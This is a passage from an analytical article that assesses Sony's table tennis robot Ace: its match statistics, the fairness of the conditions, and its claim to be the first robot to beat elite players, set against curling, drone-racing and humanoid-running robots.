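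No man ranked near 26th has played Ace in the published matches of 2026. Of the four men who did play, Okano had the highest current ranking, at 193rd. Ryuzaki was ranked 99th in 2017. Men and women are ranked separately, and a woman and a man who are both ranked 26th do not play at the same level. Ace's results against the two groups suggest how large the difference is.

Ace beat seven players whom Sony calls "ranked professionals", but only four of them had a world ranking at the time. A reader of the headline would probably assume that all seven did. Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki had no ranking in April 2026, and their best ones dated from 2017 and 2018. This doesn't make them weak, because a world ranking depends on recent results at international tournaments, and someone who stops entering them drops off the list even while still playing well. All three had played in Japanese leagues during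 the 2025–2026 season, and they are professionals by Sony's definition.

All eight professionals of 2026 play in Japanese leagues. Ace has met good players from a strong table tennis country, but it has not played anyone from China, which has dominated the sport for decades, or anyone who was in the top 25 of either list when the results came out.

### What Sony's own results can support

No journal has reviewed the results since April 2025, so they depend on Sony's word, and both Dunham and O'Brien attributed the later wins to Sony when they reported them. There is little reason to suspect that Sony invented anything. The June post names the opponents, who could publicly dispute a false score, and links to video of games against five of them, including Ono, against whom Ace had its worst result. Sony also reported all six lost games, so it does not seem to have been hiding losses.

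Selection is a more realistic worry, because Ace has played many more matches than Sony has reported. According to the project page, the coach Yamato Kawamata has been challenging it since late 2023, and Sasaki has returned for "multiple matches" since April 2025. Some of these were probably informal, and a laboratory has no duty to publish every practice session. Still, Sony chose the opponents, when to play them and which matches to report. The June table covers every match against the eight players in it, which makes it much more useful than the December summary.

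Peer review doesn't remove this problem from the April 2025 results either, since the reviewers had no part in choosing the players. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the data, and the paper's conclusion, that Ace can compete with elite players, was modest.

### How much chance there is in these numbers

If Ace were exactly as good as the five elite players it met, so that every match was a coin toss, it would win at least three of the five half the time. Three wins in five is therefore a common result for an equal player, and also for one who is somewhat better or worse.

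Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range of true win rates that fit the observed result. The true win rate here means the share of matches that Ace would win if it could play the same kind of opponent over and over without either side changing. One good method for small numbers is the Wilson interval. If Ace wins a fraction p of n matches, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

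For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 5, the interval is (0.984 ± 0.576) / 1.768, or 0.23 to 0.88. The matches in the *Nature* paper are therefore consistent with a robot that wins anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine in ten of its matches against such players.

| Result | Matches won | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Elite players, April 2025 | 3 of 5 | 23 to 88% |
| Professionals, April 2025 | 0 of 2 | 0 to 66% |
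| Professionals, 2026 | 17 of 24 | 51 to 85% |
| Women only, 2026 | 13 of 14 | 69 to 99% |
| Men only, 2026 | 4 of 10 | 17 to 69% |
| Sessions with outside umpires, 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40 to 89% |

Ace's two losses to professionals in April 2025 are also too few to prove that it was worse than professionals. A robot that won half its matches against them would lose two in a row a quarter of the time.

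Sony would have needed far more matches to show that Ace was better than the elite players. If Ace had kept winning three in five, the lower end of the interval would have passed 50% only after nearly 100 matches, which any laboratory would struggle to arrange with players of this standard. The paper's weaker claim, that Ace could compete with elite players, doesn't need that many, because a robot that couldn't compete with them would have been very unlikely to beat three out of five.

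The 24 matches in the 2026 record were not independent tests, because Ace played only eight people. If they are treated as independent, the interval for Ace's win rate starts at 51%, just above the 50% expected of a robot exactly equal to its opponents. On the same assumption, such a robot would win 17 or more of 24 matches only about 3% of the time.

Once Ono had beaten Ace twice, a third win was no surprise, because whatever helped him win the first two matches was probably still there an hour later. The third match added some information, but less than a match against a new player would have. Shiomi's six matches, a quarter of the total, mostly show how Ace does against Shiomi. A player's condition on the day matters too. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, told Sony AI's blog that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can all affect a result. A player who is tired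 or nervous in one match will often still be so in the next.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it by working out how many independent observations the data are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The average number of matches per opponent, m, is three, and ρ measures how similar the results against the same opponent are. Matches are independent if ρ is 0, while an opponent's later matches add no information to the first if ρ is 1. A standard estimate from Sony's scores puts ρ at about 0.45, though eight players are too few to estimate it precisely. At that value, the 24 matches provide as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 43 to 88%.

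Ace's true win rate against professionals like these could be a little below one half, but it is more likely to be above it, and 71% remains the best single estimate. Averaging Ace's win rates against the eight players, so that each player counts equally, also gives 71%, so the uneven number of matches per opponent did not distort the figure.

The gap between women and men is harder to put down to luck. If Ace had been equally likely to lose any of the 24 matches, there would be less than a 1% chance that at most one of its seven defeats would come against a woman. Repeated matches weaken this result too, since Ono won three of the six matches that Ace lost to men. Without him, Ace won four of seven against men, still well short of its 13 of 14 against women. The overall win rate of 71% therefore depends heavily on whom Sony invited. Had Ace played 14 matches against men and 10 against women,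 at the same win rates, it would have won about 15 of 24.

The match results alone leave some doubt about whether Ace improved against professionals after April 2025, because there are only two defeats from that month to compare with. The games are stronger evidence, since Ace won 1 of 7 in April 2025 and 37 of 53 in 2026. However, the opponents were different, and the 2025 pair consisted of one woman and one man. Sony's measurements also support an improvement, as they show Ace hitting the ball faster and with more spin than before.

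### Hirano's estimate

Hirano guessed that Ace would rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. This is the only published estimate of its place in the world rankings. She reasoned that the robot made no mistakes in a steady rally, so an opponent without an exceptional serve or great power would struggle to beat it. She thought some men have enough of both to break through its defence.

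Her guess about women is plausible. Ace won ten of eleven games against the players ranked 26th and 31st, and a top-ten player might do about as well against them. But neither woman had played Ace before her session, while a top-ten player has to keep beating opponents who have played her many times and studied her matches on video.

The figure for men looks too high. A man ranked around 50th should usually beat players ranked around 200th or lower. Ace beat Okano, but it only split its matches with Igarashi, ranked 223rd, and lost every game to Ono, ranked 357th. It won three of its seven matches against these men, the only ones with a current ranking. That record fits a ranking in the low hundreds better than one near 50th, although seven matches are too few to be sure. Hirano's own experience of playing Ace also bears only on the women's half of the comparison, and Sony does not report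 whether she had seen its matches against men.

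## Whether the contest was fair

Sony built Ace and also chose the court, the format and the opponents for its matches. Any laboratory that tests a robot against people has to make such choices, but some of Sony's helped Ace.

### The rules

Sony AI says all of Ace's matches followed the rules of the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF), the sport's governing body. Nature Asia, however, says the April 2025 matches followed the rules of the Japanese professional league. Walia adds that Ace used standard equipment on a regulation table and that its opponents were free to play any shot. Earlier robots often had modified equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin, an advantage Ace did not have.

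The scoring was less standard. Table Tennis England's *The Laws of Table Tennis* (2026), which reproduces the ITTF's text, requires a two-point lead once the score reaches 10–10. Four of the 53 games that Sony reported for 2026 ended 11–10, so in those matches a single point settled the game. This helps the weaker player a little. A player who wins a share p of all points wins a single deciding point with probability p, but reaches a two-point lead first with probability

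p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

A player with a 55% chance of winning each point has a 55% chance of winning from 10–10 with a single deciding point and a 60% chance with the two-point rule. In practice the change favoured neither side, since Ace won two of the four games.

Japan's professional T.League also allows a game to end 11–10, but Sony did not copy its format exactly. The league plays best of three only in doubles, where the deciding game starts at 6–6. Ace beat Shiomi 11–0 in a deciding game, which must have started at 0–0. Sony's phrase in June, "official competition rules", seems to refer to a mixture of ITTF and T.League rules. The ITTF's *Regulations for International Competitions* (2026) let the organisers of invitation tournaments set their own rules, so the mixture was not improper, but the claim that every match followed ITTF rules is too strong.

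The ITTF laws allow a match to be the best of any odd number of games. The usual number is five or seven, according to Saga Prefecture's *競技の見方*, a Japanese guide to watching the sport. Sony chose three in 2026, which gave human players less time to work out an unfamiliar opponent. Hirano's two matches against Ace lasted four games and 63 points in total. A single best-of-seven match lasts at least four games, and in a match of the usual length she would have had a chance to recover from losing the first two.

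Ace's serves needed an exception to the laws of table tennis, which require the server to rest the ball on the open palm of the free hand, then toss it almost straight up, without spin, at least 16 centimetres above the palm. Ace has no free hand and tosses the ball from a cup. The laws exempt only players whose physical disability prevents a correct serve. A cup need not give Ace an advantage if the toss is straight and the receiver can see the ball. The question still matters, because in April 2025 Ace won twice as many points directly from serves as the elite players did.

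Table tennis players also change ends after every game, so neither keeps the better light or background. Sony does not mention moving Ace, so its opponents probably played from the same end throughout. This would hardly matter on an evenly lit court.

### The umpires

ITTF regulations require an umpire and an assistant umpire for each match. O'Brien reports that two umpires from the Japanese Table Tennis Association judged Ace's games in the *Nature* study, which meets that standard.

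Sony AI's June account contradicts itself about the umpiring. The main text names four licensed umpires as officiating all the 2026 matches, but a footnote lists five of the nine sessions as internal assessments with no external umpires. Those five sessions, held from 17 February to 18 March, included 14 of the 24 matches. The footnote is more likely to be right because it is more specific and less favourable to Sony.

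Umpires decide whether a ball has clipped the edge of the table, whether a serve has touched the net and whether a serve is legal. The legality of a serve leaves the most room for judgement, and Ace's serve was unusual, unlike its opponents'. Even so, the lack of umpires in some matches probably changed little. Ace won ten of the 14 matches without umpires and seven of the ten with them, including its wins over Kihara and Hirano, the opponents with the highest current rankings.

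### Sony's court and first meetings

Sony built an Olympic-sized court at its headquarters to give the players what Dürr called a "level playing field" with the robot. According to Sony AI, the table tennis equipment maker Victas recruited players, helped set up the venue and gave strategic advice. But this was still Ace's home court, where the engineers had placed and tested the cameras, while a visiting player had to get used to the hall and the robot at the same time. According to Saga Prefecture, Japanese competitions normally allow up to two minutes of practice before a match, which is not much time to get used to a new kind of opponent.

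The professionals who played Ace in 2026 were volunteers, and no ranking points were at stake. Some may have tried less hard than at a tournament. Others may have played more freely, or felt more pressure because a loss to a robot would make the news. It is unclear whether these conditions favoured the players or the robot.

Ace had an advantage in first meetings. A professional normally studies an opponent on video, asks other players about them and remembers earlier matches. Ace's opponents in 2026 had never played it before, although Shiomi returned for a second session three weeks after her first. Ace had no information about them either, but this was only a small disadvantage because it varies its shots by sampling and does not plan around a particular person. Its training also included shots by other professionals, so it had practised against shots like theirs before they had seen any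 of its own.

Three of the elite players in the 2025 rounds had faced Ace before, but Sony has not published their results separately, so it is unclear whether that experience helped.

If Sony listed each session's matches in the order of play, the 2026 scores allow a rough check of whether Ace won only because it surprised its opponents. It won six of its eight first matches against these professionals (75%) and 11 of the 16 later ones (69%), so surprise alone does not explain its record. But most of the later matches took place on the same day as the first, when players had only a short session to learn from, so the scores don't show how Ace would do against someone who had spent a month preparing.

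### Billingsley's objection

Billingsley, a retired professor of mechatronics, was objecting to more than the cameras when he complained about "sledgehammer techniques". He told O'Brien he did not want to belittle the achievement, but said Sony had gone at the task "mob-handed", a British expression for turning up with a large gang.

The size of Sony's team is the weaker part of the complaint. The team had nearly 30 members and worked for over five years, but a professional player also has coaches, practice partners and childhood training, and no sport treats preparation as cheating. Billingsley's objection to Ace's all-seeing vision is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the robot has during the point.

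Cameras around the table are common in robot table tennis. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the table tennis robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 had no cameras on their bodies and relied on ten mounted around the table. The teams there competed with one another, so they all had the same view, whereas Ace's human opponents did not have the view that Ace had.

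Spranger defended Ace by saying that Sony could easily have built a robot that was simply faster than people, but had deliberately limited it. Sony tried to keep the robot's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. Spranger wanted Ace to win through AI, decision-making and tactics, and "to some extent, skill".

The evidence on shot power supports him, since Ace did not win by overpowering its opponents. JST reports that in April 2025 Ace's fastest shot travelled at 16.4 metres per second, while it returned human shots of up to 19.6. Peter Stone said that this version of Ace hit with less force and spin than people. According to Sony AI, Ace's shots in 2026 were about as fast as the professionals', but it still could not match their heaviest spin.

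Whether Ace had an advantage in reach or speed is less certain. Sony AI says the arm has "human-level reach and acceleration" but gives no figures. Walia writes that professionals exploited limits in Ace's reach and speed, which suggests that the 2025 robot had no advantage in either. Hirano, who faced the newer version with a lighter base and stronger motors, said that wherever she hit the ball, the robot seemed to be waiting there. That could be due to good anticipation or just fast movement, and Sony has not published a comparison of the new arm's movement with a person's.

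Sony did not try to match human senses. Dürr told Dunham that Ace is superhuman in both reaction speed and reading spin. In its announcement, Sony AI advertised an AI that can "perceive, decide, and act faster than humans", which fits badly with Spranger's account of a fair match.

Table tennis already has rules about what players can see. The laws reproduced by Table Tennis England forbid a server from hiding the ball from the receiver. They also require the two sides of the racket to have clearly different colours, which lets an opponent tell which rubber is about to hit the ball. A player can still disguise spin with a deceptive swing, but much of this disguise does not work against Ace's cameras, while Ace's opponents have to judge spin by eye.

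Spranger's reply therefore answers the objection about Ace's arm but not the one about its senses. It also doesn't show that he achieved his larger aim, because a program that samples its shots without studying the opponent is hardly winning through tactics. Ace's wins still count as wins at table tennis under nearly normal rules, but they are much weaker evidence that it made better decisions than the people it beat.

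### The time budget

The time left to move the racket is the time the ball takes to cross the 2.74-metre table, ignoring drag, minus the reaction time. The tabulated figures use Sony's reaction times of 20.2 milliseconds for Ace and 230 milliseconds for an elite human.

| Ball speed | Time to cross the table | Left for Ace | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 274 ms | 254 ms | 44 ms |
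| 16.4 m/s (Ace's fastest in April 2025) | 167 ms | 147 ms | −63 ms |
| 20 m/s | 137 ms | 117 ms | −93 ms |

A negative number means the ball has crossed the table before the person has begun to respond. This happens at any speed above about 12 metres per second, so Ace's opponents faced the problem too, even though Ace hit less hard than they did. The result does not depend much on Sony's exact figure for human reaction time, since a player who reacted in 150 milliseconds would still be too late for the 20-metre-per-second ball.

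Standing further from the table gives a player more time. Allowing for drag but ignoring the bounce, a ball that starts at 20 metres per second travels about 3.7 metres in 230 milliseconds. If the opponent hits it from the far end of the table, a player almost a metre behind the near end could begin to respond just as it arrived. The player would have to stand more than two metres back to have time for a swing lasting another tenth of a second. Defensive players do stand that far away, but this gives them more ground to cover and leaves them vulnerable to short shots.

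Most players solve the problem by anticipating the shot. To have 117 milliseconds to move, as Ace does, a person has to act on something seen 210 milliseconds before the opponent hits the ball. The racket is still moving toward the ball then, so the person has to guess the shot from the opponent's feet, shoulders and arm. If the opponent changes the angle of the racket at the last moment, the guess will be wrong.

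Ace can wait to react until the ball leaves the opponent's racket, when the opponent can no longer change the shot, because its reaction time is 20 milliseconds. If Walia is right that the cameras also follow the opponent's racket, Ace may get an early warning too, but it needs one much less than a human player does. Ace also usually hits the ball soon after the bounce, which puts more pressure on the opponent because the ball comes back earlier than it would from a human.

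Ace's advantage is smaller on slow balls, because a person has time to watch a gentle push or a high, looping return and choose a shot with some care. This is partly why Takenaka's knuckle serve worked. It drew a simple return that he could attack.

### An opponent without expression

Ace's opponents had to anticipate its shots from few cues. Table tennis players spend years learning to read how an opponent's feet, hips and shoulders turn before a stroke, and Ace has none of these. It also stopped before hitting, which Hirano found very hard to read in 2026. A player who practised against Ace for weeks might learn to read the movements of its arm and racket.

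Players also lacked the cues that a human opponent gives. A person who struggles with a certain serve often shows it, perhaps with a grimace or a more cautious return the next time. Mayuka Taira, who lost to Ace in December 2025, told Sony that it was very hard to predict and showed no emotion. Dunham reports that because she could not read its reactions, she could not sense which shots it disliked. eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players* adds that professionals found the experience eerie.

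Hirano told Sony AI in more detail which tactics she could not use against Ace. Against a person, she thinks about where the opponent expects the next serve and sends it somewhere else. When she is ahead, she attacks more to break an already discouraged opponent. When she is behind, she plays her normal game and waits for the opponent to become flustered by the chance of winning. She said that if Ace made a mistake, it "just resets".

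Neither Hirano nor Ace could play on the other's nerves, but only Hirano lost a tactic she normally has. She has used it against some of the best players in the world, and against Ace she could still get nervous herself.

It is less clear that opponents' nerves decided many games. If they had, Ace should have done especially well when the score was close. In 2026 it won only four of the ten games decided by one or two points, compared with 33 of the other 43. Ten games is a small sample, and close games are partly luck, but these results show no sign that Ace benefited from its opponents' nerves.

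Fatigue may have mattered more in the longer sessions. On 26 February Shiomi played four matches against Ace, ten games in all, and the last game in Sony's list is her 11–0 defeat. Ryuzaki, by contrast, lost his first match heavily and then won the next two. Sony could have reduced any fatigue by spreading the matches over several days.

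## Whether Ace was the first

Sony AI made several claims to be first in its April 2026 announcement, some much broader than others. The narrowest covers only table tennis against elite and professional players. A broader one covers expert-level play in any "commonly played competitive sport in the physical world". Just below the headline, Sony AI left out "commonly played" and called Ace "the first robot to beat elite human players in competitive physical sport".

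Each qualifier rules out some earlier machine. "Physical" rules out programs that play chess, Go or video games, including Sony's own GT Sophy. "Competitive" rules out robots that only keep a rally going with a partner, and "expert-level" rules out those that beat only amateurs. "Commonly played" rules out sports with few players, though Sony doesn't say how many players a sport needs to qualify.

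Ace first beat elite players in April 2025, a year before Sony announced it, so another robot would have to have beaten elite players before April 2025 to be the first.

### Table tennis robots before Ace

When Billingsley started his robot contests in 1983, he made the game much easier than table tennis between people. The table was two metres long and only half a metre wide, and the ball had to pass through wire frames at the net and at both ends, which kept it slow. Many early entries still had trouble returning it. In the late 1980s Russell Andersson, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a robot that could play against people under these rules, but it never had to cover a full-size table or return a hard topspin drive.

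Forpheus, which the Japanese automation company Omron has shown at trade fairs since 2013, stands over one end of a full-size table and rallies with visitors. Omron designed it as a coach, so it adjusts its shots to the visitor's level and tries to keep the rally going. A robot can become very good at this without trying to win a point, but an opponent would look for shots it can't return.

Most research on table tennis robots before 2024 did not involve competitive matches. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier robots that could return balls, hit a target, smash or rally cooperatively, but reports that none had played a full game against an unfamiliar human opponent. The robot it describes, built at Google DeepMind, played such games.

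### DeepMind's arm

The DeepMind robot was a six-jointed industrial arm on two rails, which gave it eight joints, the same number as Ace. Two cameras followed the ball at 125 pictures a second. Another 20 cameras tracked lights on the opponent's racket, so people had to play with a special racket and got a session to practice with it.

Its program had two levels. The lower level had 17 small networks, each with its own skill or style, such as hitting a forehand to the left or returning a backspin serve. Each time the opponent hit the ball in a rally, a controller on the upper level chose one network to return it. The controller looked up how well each network had performed on similar balls and applied a few simple rules, such as aiming at the opponent's weaker side. It also kept a score for each network and updated it after every shot. It then drew at random from a shortlist, favouring the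 networks with better scores, so that people could not easily predict the next shot.

Much of this resembles the version of Ace that played in April 2025, which also had a set of separate networks and a random draw. Both teams also started simulated practice from shots that people had played. D'Ambrosio and colleagues collected about 14,000 of these rally shots, most of them from sessions with more than 50 opponents over three months. Ace was therefore not the first table tennis robot to learn in this way. DeepMind's arm also took account of how its opponent was playing, which Ace's shot selection does not do.

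To test the arm, a professional coach rated 59 volunteers, and the robot then played 29 of them. It won 13 matches, or 45%. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to everyone the coach had rated as advanced or higher, winning about a third of the points in those matches. These results are consistent with a split of seven beginners, eleven intermediate players and eleven stronger players.

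The rules also protected the robot arm. It could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could win a point until the robot had returned the serve. In normal play, a good server wins some points outright and sets up others, as both Ace and its opponents did. The players also replayed any point in which the ball went higher than about two metres, because the cameras could lose sight of it.

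Spin was the arm's clearest weakness. It returned about 60% of topspin balls at an estimated 80 rad/s, or 13 revolutions per second. The rate fell to 50% with some backspin and quickly dropped to zero with more. The skilled players noticed this, and those who mentioned backspin in their comments after the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won. Sony reports that Ace returned over 75% of balls at spins of up to 450 rad/s. The two teams faced different opponents and measured spin differently, but differences in measurement alone can't explain a gap this wide.

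D'Ambrosio and colleagues called DeepMind's arm the first robot learning system to reach "amateur human level performance" in an interactive competitive sport against people it had never played. This is compatible with Sony's claim because it covers only amateur-level play. DeepMind's advanced players had typically played for more than three years and had some coaching, far less than Sony expected of its elite players. DeepMind's arm could not beat the advanced players, whereas Ace won three of five matches against the elite players.

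*From Hitter to Player* (2026), a paper on humanoid table tennis, lists the DeepMind paper as having appeared at a major robotics conference in 2025. No other table tennis robot from before April 2025 seems to have a better record against people. Sony's narrowest claim therefore holds, at least for elite players. For professionals, it holds only from December 2025, when Ace first beat one in a match.

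### Curly, the curling robot

Curling casts doubt on the claims about sport in general. Two teams take turns sliding heavy stones along a sheet of ice towards a target. Teammates sweep the ice in front of a moving stone to make it travel further and straighter. The ice changes during the match, so a throw that was perfect early on may later miss.

Dong-Ok Won, Klaus-Robert Müller and Seong-Whan Lee described their robot Curly in *An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework enables curling* (*Science Robotics*, 2020). They had trained it in simulation, and a match leaves no time to retrain when the ice changes, so they gave the network information about how recent throws had gone to let it correct the next one. A second robot at the far end of the ice tracked where the stones were and how they had moved, according to Cosmos' *Curly's a competitor*.

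Curly won three of its four official matches against top-ranked South Korean women's teams and the reserve squad of the national wheelchair team. *Deep reinforcement learning enables robot to beat humans in Olympic sport*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, described the result in terms very close to those Sony would use more than five years later.

There are good reasons to discount Curly's results a little. Yale Scientific's *Curly the Robot* (2021) points out that Curly cannot sweep, so the matches weren't quite like Olympic ones. Stix reports in *Scientific American* that no brooms were used, which deprived the women's teams of a skill they had practised for years. But the wheelchair players lost nothing, because wheelchair curling has no sweeping. Four matches are also very few, since a team exactly as good as its opponents would win at least three of them about 31% of the time.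 Ace's three wins in five against elite players, however, are even weaker evidence.

The larger difference is in the task. Curling needs a precise physical action, but Curly had time to plan it, taking one to two minutes over each throw. Its opponents changed the problem only between throws, as a chess player does between moves, and nobody could interfere with the stone once it had left the robot.

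### Drones against champion pilots

Drone racing is closer to table tennis in speed. Pilots steer drones through a series of gates, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2019, autonomous drones were far behind human pilots. Fortune (2019) reported that the best one at a championship in Texas, built at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, took 11 seconds to finish a course that a professional pilot finished in six.

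Two and a half years later, a drone called Swift was beating champions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced it against three pilots who had each had a week to practise on the track. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, a former Drone Racing League world champion; four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won another international title; and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion. Overall it won 15 of 25 races, or 60%, the same rate at which Ace beat its elite opponents in April 2025.

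Swift won 15 of 25 races, but that alone doesn't prove it was better than the pilots, since an equal racer would win at least that many about a fifth of the time. Its speed is stronger evidence. Swift's best race was half a second faster than the best human one, and only two of its ten defeats came from being slower. It hit a gate in four of the others and collided with the opponent in the remaining four.

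Swift found the gates with an onboard camera and estimated its position from the images and from onboard measurements of its motion. A network trained by reinforcement learning turned that estimate into commands. The simulator was not accurate enough at first, so the team flew the real drone while outside cameras recorded its exact position, measured the simulator's errors and trained the network further with those errors included. Sony later used learned corrections to improve Ace's simulator too. But Swift raced without outside cameras. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote that earlier drones that depended on such cameras could not be compared fairly with human pilots, who see only what their own drone sees. By that standard, the cameras around the court gave Ace an advantage that Swift did not have.

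Swift had some advantages over the human pilots. Its latency was 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it could sense its own acceleration, which the pilots could not do from the ground. But the pilots' cameras sent four times as many pictures a second.

The University of Zurich laboratory that built the Swift drone announced it much as Sony later announced Ace. The university's *Challenge Accepted* compared the drone with Deep Blue and AlphaGo and called it the first autonomous system capable of beating human champions at a physical sport. It dated Deep Blue's victory to 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. A second university page, *AI Drone beats Human World Champions*, made the claim for any "real physical sport designed for and by humans". The *Nature* paper was more careful, qualifying its claim of world-champion-level performance by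 an autonomous mobile robot with "to our knowledge".

All this happened on a track the researchers had set up in a hangar. In April 2025 a team from Delft won a race in Abu Dhabi, where others had designed both the track and the drone. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that the organisers supplied identical hardware to the autonomous teams, allowed a single camera on each drone and banned all outside tracking. Kumar, in *AI drone beats human pilot*, counts 14 teams in the finals week. After separate competitions for machines and people, the best of each met in a knockout tournament of two-lap races.

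The Delft drone beat three human champions in a row. The official results list its times as 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, but give no finishing times for its human opponents, who had probably crashed. They list no time for either side in the final. Wins against opponents with no finishing time are weak evidence of speed, but the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than the drone's semi-final. Two other autonomous drones lost to people in the quarter-finals, so this was a victory for one team's drone rather than for autonomous drones in general.

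TU Delft acknowledged that Zurich had been first to beat champions, but claimed to be the first to beat human pilots in an international competition. *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, in the university's newspaper Delta, called it the first such win in an official drone race. Zurich's claim covered physical sport, Delft's added a competition run by outsiders, and Sony's added that the sport must be commonly played. None of these additions is dishonest, but each was needed because someone else had already made the simpler claim.

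In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won a rematch for the human side, beating a drone from another team, TII Racing, by five races to four. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, and DroneLife (2026) both report that the drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover. The defeat doesn't undo the earlier first, but it does mean that when Sony made its announcement three months later, autonomous drones could still beat the best pilots only some of the time.

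### Is drone racing a physical sport?

Sony could answer that drone racing isn't physical in the relevant sense. Even Bahnam and colleagues call the sport a form of e-sports, which gives this answer some support. The pilot sits still and moves two thumbs, while a table tennis player has to move their whole body into position, so beating a pilot doesn't show that a machine can outdo a human body.

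The robot's task, however, is entirely physical. Swift had to fly a real drone, and a mistake could crash it. Sony's phrase "in the physical world" describes where the robot acts, and on that reading Swift qualifies.

The more important difference is that a table tennis robot has to react to its opponent's last shot, or it would miss nearly every ball. A racing drone can ignore its rival and win by flying the course faster, because the gates don't move. Kaufmann and colleagues describe Swift as unaware of its opponent. It flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind, and the Delft drone could not detect other drones either. An opponent can still get in the way, as in Swift's four collisions, and Kim complained of disturbed air from the drone ahead of him.

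### The half marathon in Beijing

On 19 April 2026, three days before Sony's announcement, a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) gives the human record as 57:20. The robot averaged almost 7 metres per second over the 21.1 kilometres, about 14% faster than the record holder, Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda.

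The winner navigated by itself. Another Honor robot, steered by remote control, finished sooner, in 48:19, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It lost because the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57:59.

The robot beat Kiplimo's record time without racing him, since he had set it in Lisbon the month before. The conditions also differed from those of a human race. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) describes robots setting off 30 seconds apart, each followed by a judge in a golf cart who recorded battery swaps and rule violations. People ran the same course that day, but published plans called for barriers or strips of greenery to separate them from the robots (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025).

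The humanoid distance-running record came too late to undercut Sony's claim, although distance running is at least as common as table tennis and a world record is well above expert level. In April 2025, when Ace played its first elite opponents, the best humanoid in the first Beijing race took two hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, a time that many amateur runners beat comfortably. Humanoids have become faster since. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that in August 2026 one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over.

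One could also object that nobody "plays" a half marathon. The verb itself matters little, but a runner, unlike a table tennis player, has no opponent trying to make the next move harder. Running at record speed on two legs is still very hard for a machine.

### The rivals side by side

The table lists the contests in chronological order, using the publication date where the contest date is uncertain.

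| Robot | Result | Human opposition | Does the opponent change the task from moment to moment? | Sensors on board? | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curly, 2020 | Won 3 of 4 matches | Top-ranked women's teams and national wheelchair reserves | Only between throws | Partly; a second robot watched the ice | No sweeping |
| Swift, 2022 | Won 15 of 25 races | Three champion pilots | Slightly | Yes | Races staged by the researchers |
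| DeepMind's arm, 2024 | Won 13 of 29 matches | Beginners to advanced amateurs | Yes | No | Only people served, with no points on the serve |
| Delft's drone, April 2025 | Won 3 of 3 races | Three champion pilots | Slightly | Yes | Set by outside organisers |
| Ace, April 2025 | Won 3 of 5 matches against elite players and 0 of 2 against professionals | Elite players and professionals | Yes | No | Close to standard, with serves from a cup |
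| Honor's humanoid, April 2026 | 50:26 against a record of 57:20 | None in the same race | No | Unclear | Battery swaps and staggered starts |

Swift and the Delft drone beat people who stood higher in their sport than Ace's elite opponents did in table tennis, and they did it without cameras around the course. Ace's advantage is that it beat expert players who changed its task with every stroke. DeepMind's arm faced the same kind of task but lost to every advanced player, while the robots that beat champions had a fixed course.

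### Which "first" survives

Ace was not "the first robot to beat elite human players in competitive physical sport." Curly had beaten expert curling teams by 2020, and curling is a competitive physical sport. Sony could exclude Curly because its matches had no sweeping, but it would then have to explain why Ace should count when it serves from a cup. If drone racing is a physical sport, Swift is a second, stronger counterexample.

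The wording with "commonly played" is defensible because far more people play table tennis than race drones or play curling, and no robot seems to have beaten experts at a similarly popular sport before April 2025. But the claim depends on the sport's popularity, which has little to do with robotics. If drone racing became as popular as tennis, Swift would count as the first instead of Ace, even though its flying had not improved.

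Stone's claim that Ace was the first AI system to perceive, reason and act effectively in fast-changing real environments is wrong, because Swift had already done this at over 100 kilometres an hour. Sony also said that Ace showed for the first time the "potential" of physical AI to outperform human experts in interactive, real-time tasks. This is harder to test, because "potential" could cover almost any result. The claim is reasonable if "interactive" means that an opponent keeps changing what the robot has to do, but if sharing a course with an opponent is enough, Swift showed this before Ace did.

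A better claim, based on the opponent's role rather than popularity, is that Ace is the first robot known to have beaten expert players at a full-size sport in which each of the opponent's shots is different and the robot has a fraction of a second to respond. This wording also makes clear that the milestone was Ace's wins over elite players in April 2025.

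## How Ace's wins compare with those of Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are famous because each beat one of the best players alive, and because later programs became too strong for any human to beat at chess or Go. Ace has not beaten a player of that standard so far, and people can still beat it, though the two older wins were also less clear-cut at the time than they look now.

### The matches

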